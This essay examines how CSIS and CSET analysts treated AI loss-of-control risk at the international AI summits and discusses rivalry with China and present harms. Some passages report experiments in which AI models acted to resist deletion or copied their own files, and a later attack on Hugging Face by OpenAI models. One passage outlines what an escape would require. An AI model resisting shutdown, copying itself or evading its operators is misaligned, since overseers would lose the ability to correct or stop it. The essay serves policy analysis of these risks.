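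The example shows that safety and capabilities researchers share tools, so progress in one field can help the other, but it doesn't show that they share goals. The results of reinforcement learning depend on what the trainer rewards. A rater who marks down bomb-making instructions rewards restraint, while a developer who rewards correct solutions to hard problems gets a model that solves more of them, possibly by methods nobody would approve of. Better planning also removes one of the weaknesses that made delegates at Bletchley Park consider the systems of 2023 easy to control. A skeptic could use the same example to argue that safety research gave developers a method for building systems that are harder to control.

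The history is also more complicated than Shea-Blymyer suggested. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs long before anyone used it to improve a chatbot's behavior, so the general method did not begin as a safety technique. He said human feedback had "worked really well", but his example was a user asking about bombs, which is misuse rather than loss of control. Success in refusing such requests does little to settle the fear, reported in Frank's CSIS debrief on Bletchley Park, that the method would fail once models did things that human raters could not judge.

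Shea-Blymyer made a better argument, more briefly, in the same answer. Human feedback also made ChatGPT more attentive to what people need and want. In that case a safety technique helped make a product people wanted to use, which gave developers a commercial reason to invest in the technique. He said that, similarly, people would not fly if they thought planes were unsafe, and added that engineers understand how to build planes much better than how to build safe AI.

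But passengers hear about crashes, and aviation authorities inspect aircraft before anyone buys a ticket. As with Frank's hopes for markets, customer demand encourages only the kinds of safety that customers can see, and someone else has to check for the rest.

Shea-Blymyer's own proposals would help with that. He called better transparency about AI testing one of his "hobby horses", because current tests, and especially what developers publish about them, make it hard to tell whether one system is safer than another. He also thought that ways of reporting AI incidents had gained support at the summit. His center was already studying the subject, and its newsletter that month lists a report by Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase on what a mandatory reporting system should contain.

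Both measures could help prevent loss of control. But he raised them when asked about governance in general, before he mentioned replication. He also did not say what a developer should disclose about a model's ability to copy itself. He still came closer than Caroli to treating the risk as a serious agenda item, since he named it, criticized the summit's neglect of it and had practical measures in mind.

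### The evidence on resistance and replication

When Nagorski asked what people were not worried enough about, Shea-Blymyer mentioned deepfakes first and then turned to "the more extreme ends". He cited Apollo Research and Palisade Research, two organizations that study dangerous behavior in AI models. He said they had reported on AI systems that acted as if to resist deletion after researchers told them they might be replaced. He also mentioned a recent Chinese report suggesting that some systems could copy the core of their model onto another system.

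Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for Macron, had said there was no evidence at the time of AI escaping human control. The studies are a partial answer, since they gave evidence that some models could behave in ways that would matter in an escape, but none reported an actual escape.

Critics of such experiments object that researchers invent the situation, and that pointed instructions can draw out behavior a model would seldom show in ordinary use. A model trained on human writing has also absorbed many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, and it may be continuing one. The researchers can reply that their job is to look for trouble in unusual conditions, because a model with millions of users will eventually encounter them. Both points are reasonable. These experiments can show that a behavior is possible, but they provide little evidence of how often it would happen.

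As Shea-Blymyer described it, the Chinese replication result concerned a model copying its files to another computer. That is the easy part of escaping if researchers have already given the model access to that computer. To escape, a model would also have to get onto computers that nobody had given it access to, obtain enough computing power to keep running, and evade its operators' attempts to find it.

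The ministers at Seoul had worried about a model's "capability or propensity" to evade oversight. The copying experiment was mainly about capability and the reports of resistance were mainly about propensity, but together they did not show that any model in ordinary use had both. Shea-Blymyer's wording allowed for this, since he said the systems had acted "sort of" to resist deletion and contrasted the "evidence right now" of misuse with "fears" and "threats" about control. "A real concern" fairly describes the evidence at that stage.

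It was also better evidence than CSET had in 2023, when its report on the roundtable with Google DeepMind called concerns about such capabilities "speculative". The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models supports Shea-Blymyer's warning more strongly than anything he could have cited in February 2025, though it was not a full loss of control.

### Whether an accident would change the politics

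Shea-Blymyer said that six months earlier he would have expected harms and risks to remain a big part of the discussion. Allen and Adamson at CSIS had predicted in May 2024 that they would not. Shea-Blymyer thought politics had mattered as much as technology. He recalled President Trump's first executive order on AI, in 2019, as being about both competition and safety, and thought the focus on safety had since been lost partly because AI safety had become politicized.

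He told Nagorski that the discussion might change again "if we discover more harms", or after an AI catastrophe, "a plane crash of AI systems", though he called such predictions really hard.

Loss of control returned to lawmaking sooner than this suggests, and without a catastrophe. By November 2025 it appeared in a new California law, SB 53, in a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). Apollo studies this risk, so it has an interest in showing that the subject matters, but anyone can check the documents it names. Apollo also complained that policymakers had no shared understanding of what "loss of control" means in practice. The full report (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) presents loss of control as a threat to national security,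 an argument more likely to succeed in Washington than an appeal to AI safety.

Toner had noticed the change too. She told 80,000 Hours that concerns about superintelligence had come up more in Congress over the previous six to twelve months. She guessed that legislators had learned the basics of AI since the release of ChatGPT, and that company chiefs had begun to speak openly about superintelligence and job losses. She called the progress of SB 53 "an astonishing triumph of sensible policymaking over distorted rhetoric". The bill was a smaller step than SB 1047, which California's governor had vetoed in 2024.

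Before the incidents of mid-2026, most Americans already wanted AI developers to slow down. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters favored a careful approach and two in ten preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 percent held that view in February, while 2 percent said "too slowly". In October, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64 percent agreed, including majorities of both parties, while 8 percent said "too slowly".

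Between the Pew and AP-NORC polls, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and halted training of its latest models. These events come closest to the discovery of "more harms" that Shea-Blymyer described, yet the share of Americans who were worried, already a majority, hardly changed. The pollsters did not ask identical questions, so they could have missed a small shift, but their results show no sign of the sudden change of mind that might follow a plane crash.

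People who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast may be worried about their jobs or their children's schoolwork rather than about losing control of AI. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, and that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026), which covers the same poll, reports that 55 percent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year.

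Public worry had a limited effect on the federal government and the summits. The Indian hosts moved further from safety in February 2026, and in May President Trump delayed the order on voluntary review of advanced models. Both decisions came before the attack on Hugging Face, so they do not show how governments respond to a serious incident. Foreign-policy institutions were taking up the subject by then. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. The Geneva summit in June 2027 will be a better test of Shea-Blymyer's forecast because it will be the first in the series since the incidents.

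### Loss of control in CSET's other work

CSET's newsletter covered Paris under the heading "At Paris AI Summit, Safety Is Out and Competition Is In". The CSET editors described the same change as Shea-Blymyer, but they found it most notable that several countries, above all the United States and France, tried to present themselves as leading places to develop AI. They did not mention loss of control or say whether the change worried them. The same issue lists an article on the summit by three other CSET researchers, Mia Hoffmann, Mina Narayanan and Owen Daniels, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The question in its title is whether Paris would produce a unified approach to governance or "just be another conference".

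Most of CSET's stated priorities for 2025 were not about loss of control. Its *Letter from the Executive Director* lists military and cybersecurity uses of AI, the technical side of securing AI, and the AI workforce. Securing AI could include keeping a model within its limits, but the letter does not mention this.

The center's largest publication on frontier AI that year shows how an analysis could omit the risk of losing control even when its source material included it. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared five American proposals for governing advanced AI and looked for the assumptions behind them. Its summaries of the proposals refer to control several times.

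| Proposal | What the CSET summary includes on control |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's approach, written for the Bletchley Park summit | Tests for power-seeking behavior; work on aligning superintelligence |
| *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues | Assessing whether models are controllable |
| California's SB 1047 | Mass harm by a model acting without human oversight; full shutdown |
| Senators' framework on extreme risks | None; the focus is on weapons |
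| AI Now Institute's "Zero Trust" proposal | None; the focus is on consumers and competition |

Narayanan and colleagues wrote that most of the proposals assume frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and that this probably reflects fears about AI "enhancing the abilities of malicious actors". That explanation covers misuse but leaves out the references to control in three of the five summaries. They noted that only SB 1047 assumes developers can shut a model down completely, and took this as a sign of how much its drafters relied on controlling computing power. They did not ask whether a model might resist being shut down, although Shea-Blymyer had cited reports of something similar nine months earlier. Their aim of comparing the proposals without judging their merits explains some of this restraint.

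Their practical conclusions are much closer to Shea-Blymyer's. All five proposals depend on developers sharing information, so they suggested that policymakers fund research on ways to share it. They also pointed out that frameworks for reporting incidents were neither standardized nor widely used. CSET's researchers broadly agreed on openness about testing and accidents, whether or not they had loss of control in mind.

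The newsletter issue that announced the report was the last by its editor, Alex Friedland. In it, CSET (2025) linked to a call for a pause on superintelligence signed by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Bannon, but only as further reading below an item on OpenAI's corporate restructuring. CSET then paused the newsletter until 2026. This interrupted the center's most regular commentary shortly before the New Delhi summit, so it is hard to tell what its staff thought of that meeting.

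Toner's interview is better evidence that Shea-Blymyer was not alone at CSET. The phrase "loss of control" was Wiblin's, but Toner took the danger seriously and told 80,000 Hours that the field needed people willing to engage with the possibility of an AI takeover. She also worried that a common remedy, keeping the most advanced AI in a few trusted hands, would give those few enormous power. She preferred measures that might help with both problems, including disclosure by companies, more technical expertise in government, AI systems that monitor other AI systems, and research into why models behave as they do. Such research directly addresses Shea-Blymyer's complaint that people do not understand these systems well enough.

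Toner had not decided whether AI would remain a tool or become something more independent. If it remained a tool, she thought, fears of a takeover would not apply. She was waiting for evidence such as agents that could regularly complete long, messy tasks in the real world. In September 2025, agents still could not book flights reliably. The OpenAI agents that got past obstacles in 2026 are evidence against AI being only a tool, even though people had set their initial tasks.

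She also gave a reason why CSET might write about this danger less than its senior staff think about it. She said readers stop listening if they expect every paper to conclude that the risks are very high and call for severe measures. She considered it one of CSET's strengths that it did not write this way.

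## What safety was said to distract from: rivalry with China or present harms

People who thought the summits paid too much attention to catastrophic risks from AI disagreed about what governments should worry about instead. Critics in Washington usually pointed to rivalry with China, while trade unions and rights groups were concerned about the harm AI already does and the power of the companies that sell it. The CSIS and CSET analysts discussed both in their summit commentary, but none claimed that concern about loss of control had drawn attention away from either.

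### China as a guest at Bletchley Park

In Part 1 of CSIS's debrief, Frank noticed that the talks on cyberattacks seemed to have covered only non-state attackers. In Washington, much of the worry was about China, including the theft of AI laboratories' intellectual property, industrial espionage carried out with AI, and signs that Beijing was using generative AI to strengthen disinformation campaigns against the United States. Frank's explanation was that, after such an effort to rise above strategic competition by inviting China, it would have been "incongruous" for the talks to turn into a quarrel between rivals.

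Frank's account is the closest either center came to describing a concession to another government. Frank said that delegates avoided discussing misuse by states while China was in the room, but did not say that anyone had agreed to avoid it. Caroli later explained the Paris agenda by what France wanted for itself. Nothing in the debrief suggests that the British included loss of control, or softened the wording on it, to suit China. Neither center argued that they did, though someone could. Rivals can discuss a danger that comes from the machine more comfortably than espionage, because discussing it doesn't involve accusing any government.

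Frank expected the friendly mood to give way on this issue, and it did. In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on Chinese theft of American innovation, titled "Stealth Stealing". In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner of CSET discussed distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. She cited a report by Anthropic that three Chinese firms had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. The firms were breaking a supplier's terms of service rather than hacking for a government, but they posed the kind of threat to intellectual property that Frank had found missing from the talks.

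In Part 2 of the CSIS debrief, Frank called China's inclusion "a boon to international AI safety", because its signature on the Bletchley Declaration gave governments a common language for discussing shared interests. Frank doubted that Britain could remain an independent arbiter in the long run, because it agrees with the United States on most technology and security policy and the two countries are home to most of the leading laboratories. The European Union or China might therefore challenge Britain's role as host. Although rivalry made the talks harder to run, Frank did not see it as a reason to stop them.

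China agreed that frontier AI could be dangerous, but it was not part of the agreement to test whether particular models were. CSET's newsletter attributed that agreement to "like-minded governments" and the main developers.

### Rivalry at Seoul and Paris

Allen and Adamson mention China once in their CSIS commentary on Seoul, to say that the organizers invited it only to the ministers' meeting, as they had at Bletchley Park. They don't explain why. They welcome the growth of safety institutes among "advanced democratic countries" but don't ask what a network of such countries could do about a dangerous model built in China. This omission matters for loss of control because a model that can copy itself to outside computers could spread beyond the country where it was trained.

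After the Paris summit, Tom Nagorski of The Cipher Brief asked Shea-Blymyer how much DeepSeek and China strengthened the case for forgetting the guardrails and going fast. Shea-Blymyer replied that this was "a core part" of diplomatic strategy and that an "us-versus-them" perspective was driving the race. He did not want people to be "blindsided by the risks". Later he complained of a "regime of compete and only compete", in which it was hard to grasp the range of threats. These included loss of control as well as present problems, such as language models that work badly in less common languages and the widening pay gaps that some economists expect.

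Shea-Blymyer therefore saw competition as the distraction from both present and future dangers. In the CSIS commentary on Paris, Caroli reported a similar complaint from civil-society organizations, which objected to the summit's focus on "advancing the AI race". Caroli also noted that China had signed the Paris statement but the United States had not, which makes it harder to blame China alone for the lack of agreement.

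### Harris and the critics of Bletchley Park

The complaint about present harms was loudest at the first summit. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, quotes an open letter sent to Rishi Sunak two days before the summit opened by more than 100 organizations, experts and campaigners, including Amnesty International, Mozilla and Britain's Trades Union Congress. The signatories called the summit a closed-door event, "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems whose makers wanted to shape the rules. Their examples of present harms were workers fired by an algorithm, borrowers unfairly profiled because of their identity or postcode, predictive policing, and artists and small businesses losing out to a few large companies.

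The signatories also argued that dealing with these problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". This is partly right, since independent audits and regulators who understand AI would help with both. But a regulator who could detect bias in loan decisions would still need different tests to determine whether a model could evade its operators.

Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, raised the same concerns in a speech at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day. Frank described the speech as arguably "a more diplomatic version" of the critics' case, and quoted her asking, of a senior who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, "is that not existential for him?" The full text, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), contains similar questions about a woman threatened with deepfake photographs,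 a father wrongly imprisoned after biased facial recognition, and democracy threatened by widespread disinformation.

Harris was less critical of the summit's agenda than the single quotation suggests. Before giving these examples, she said that threats to humanity's existence "without question, are profound" and demand global action. She called the present harms "additional threats" and asked governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". In the same speech, she announced the American safety institute and rejected the "false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation, a choice Vance came close to embracing in Paris.

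But Harris's full spectrum left out loss of control. Her examples of existential threats were cyberattacks and biological weapons, both forms of misuse. A reader who knew the American position only from this speech would have thought the argument in London was about weapons and discrimination.

Frank summarized the critics' complaint without endorsing it. They said that powerful corporate interests had co-opted AI safety and that policymakers were abandoning the people who worked on bias and labor rights. Frank thought policymakers were underestimating this skepticism, and that it had not helped that most of the civil-society groups in town were left off the guest list and met at the British Library instead. Organizers of the AI Fringe, a separate series of events in London and elsewhere in the UK, had tried to include more voices and widen the discussion beyond frontier AI. But Frank treated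 the anger mainly as a political problem to manage, because the critics "need to feel empowered, not threatened, by AI". Frank also criticized the advocates for often seeming to reject any role for AI in reducing bias, for example in law enforcement.

Frank's two accounts of the opposition are hard to reconcile. Frank describes the skeptics as "a large community" in Part 1, but in Part 2 reports a broad consensus, "with a few notable outliers", that the summit's themes deserved their place. Both can be true only if the consensus was mainly among the people invited, which was one of the critics' complaints.

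Allen and Adamson came closer to saying that safety had displaced attention to present harms. They wrote that Bletchley Park marked "a distinct shift from the prior focus on 'AI ethics' in policy circles". Work on AI ethics had dealt largely with fairness and discrimination, so the critics could have quoted the sentence as support. Allen and Adamson offered it as evidence of how quickly governments had mobilized around safety. Toner and Fist, at CSET, had at least warned that rules for frontier AI would not solve problems of fairness and discrimination.

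### Whether fear of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of the distraction charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different kinds of harm, how likely the harms were or how serious they would be.

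Headlines about existential risk raised people's estimates of AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment.

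This is good evidence that an ordinary reader can worry about both, but weaker evidence about a summit, where ministers have two days and a limited number of sessions. A research review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), makes the same distinction, treating the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention as open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

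The summit agendas offer some evidence on whether safety crowded out present harms. Bletchley Park covered AI's effects on society as well as frontier risk. If the two were competing for space, present harms should have gained when the French removed frontier risk almost entirely from the Paris agenda. The Paris statement did mention jobs, but by Ó hÉigeartaigh's account present harms gained little, and investment seems to have gained most. Caroli reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called Paris a "missed opportunity", the same words the signatories of the 2023 letter had used about Bletchley Park for nearly the opposite reason.

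### The case for putting competition first

The argument about China is harder to answer because it is also about safety. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, the United States gives up progress and the dangerous system still gets built, under a government that Americans trust less. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned senators in May 2023 that regulation might slow American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress".

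Toner answered this the following month in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023), a Foreign Affairs essay written with Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding. She was then on the board of OpenAI, whose chief executive had raised the worry. The three agreed that it would be bad for the United States to cripple its own industry while China's flourished, but thought this unlikely. Chinese researchers had told them that their country's language models were at least two or three years behind. Much Chinese work reproduced and adjusted research from abroad. The essay compared China to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would probably slow down if the leaders did.

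They also pointed to obstacles inside China. Of the Chinese language models whose chips they could identify, 17 used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three used Chinese ones. Censorship forced developers to make their chatbots less useful. One chief executive joked that a model could not even count to ten, because eight and nine could be taken as a reference to the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Draft rules from April 2023 would have made developers verify the truth of their training data. The authors compared American fears to the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when officials based policy on Soviet advantages that did not exist.

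CSET publicized the essay as Toner's, but her colleagues did not all agree with it. On 6 December 2023, five weeks after Bletchley Park, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang presented the competition argument to a Senate forum on doomsday scenarios, in the most forceful version to come from either center. Both had worked on Chinese scientific sources for the Central Intelligence Agency before joining CSET. In *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum*, Hannas and Chang (2023) cited the essay as a reasonable argument that the United States had room to slow down for a while, and asked how long that would remain true.

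They gave four reasons for doubt. First, China was following quickly, and they quoted Ding and Xiao's own study, which found the best Chinese models "not far behind" those of the West. Second, China could gain more from applying AI widely than from having the best model. Third, it had long experience of acquiring foreign technology, legally and illegally. Fourth, it was funding routes to human-level AI that do not depend on large language models, so comparing chatbots could miss its progress. They concluded that giving China the first-mover advantage carried "as much danger" as the problem of AI safety "narrowly defined".

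Even here, Hannas and Chang did not call safety a distraction. They weighed the two dangers equally and believed that the United States could not keep its lead without policies for safe and responsible innovation. They mainly asked for better information, from a national center that would follow Chinese science through public sources. Without one, they argued, nobody could judge how fast to go or what risks to accept. CSET researchers, including Hannas, had been proposing such a center since 2020, so the conclusion was familiar. It is still sensible, because a government that overestimates its rival may take unnecessary risks.

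### How the reply to the competition argument changed

The essay's estimate of the American lead, "years, not months", has not held up. Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14. By that measure, the estimate was too high even when Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote it. Lim (2025), in *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S.*, reported CSIS's view that a lead of more than a year or two was no longer realistic. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* cites a 2026 British government assessment that puts the best Chinese open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, about eight months behind.

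The essay's point that Chinese developers follow in the slipstream of American ones has held up better. By Epoch AI's count, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and distillation lets developers draw directly on the leader's work. But Toner told the Senate in 2026 that distillation was probably not the main reason China could keep up, and that Chinese scientists were "genuinely innovative". So if American developers slowed down, Chinese ones might slow down less than the essay implied.

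Toner kept her conclusion but changed her argument for it. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she still relied partly on Chinese weakness, telling senators that China was far from overtaking the United States and that the threat that it might was no "knock-down argument" against regulation. By 2026 she relied more on the argument that certain rules would have few drawbacks. She wanted companies to disclose the results of safety tests, the goals they train models to pursue, their reasons for thinking their safeguards sufficient, and how far AI was automating their own research. A competitor would mostly want other things, such as the model files, training methods and chip designs. A government can require these disclosures whether the lead is seven months or three years.

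Toner's 2026 case for disclosure does not cover more demanding measures. A long pause in training, which delegates at Bletchley Park had raised as a possibility, could use up a seven-month lead. Hannas and Chang's question about how fast China is moving would then matter a great deal, and Toner does not answer it there.

The two sides at CSET also differed over what winning would achieve. Hannas and Chang wanted liberal democracies, not the Chinese Communist Party, to decide how AI "aligns" with human values. That assumes the winner can make a system follow the values it chooses. Toner told senators in 2024 that many company heads and respected experts thought people might be unable to control AI smarter than themselves. At the 2026 hearing, according to CSET, she told Senator Josh Hawley that for now the winner of any race between the United States and China "is the AI". She still thought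 it very important for American industry to stay ahead, but not "at the expense of AI overrunning the entire planet".
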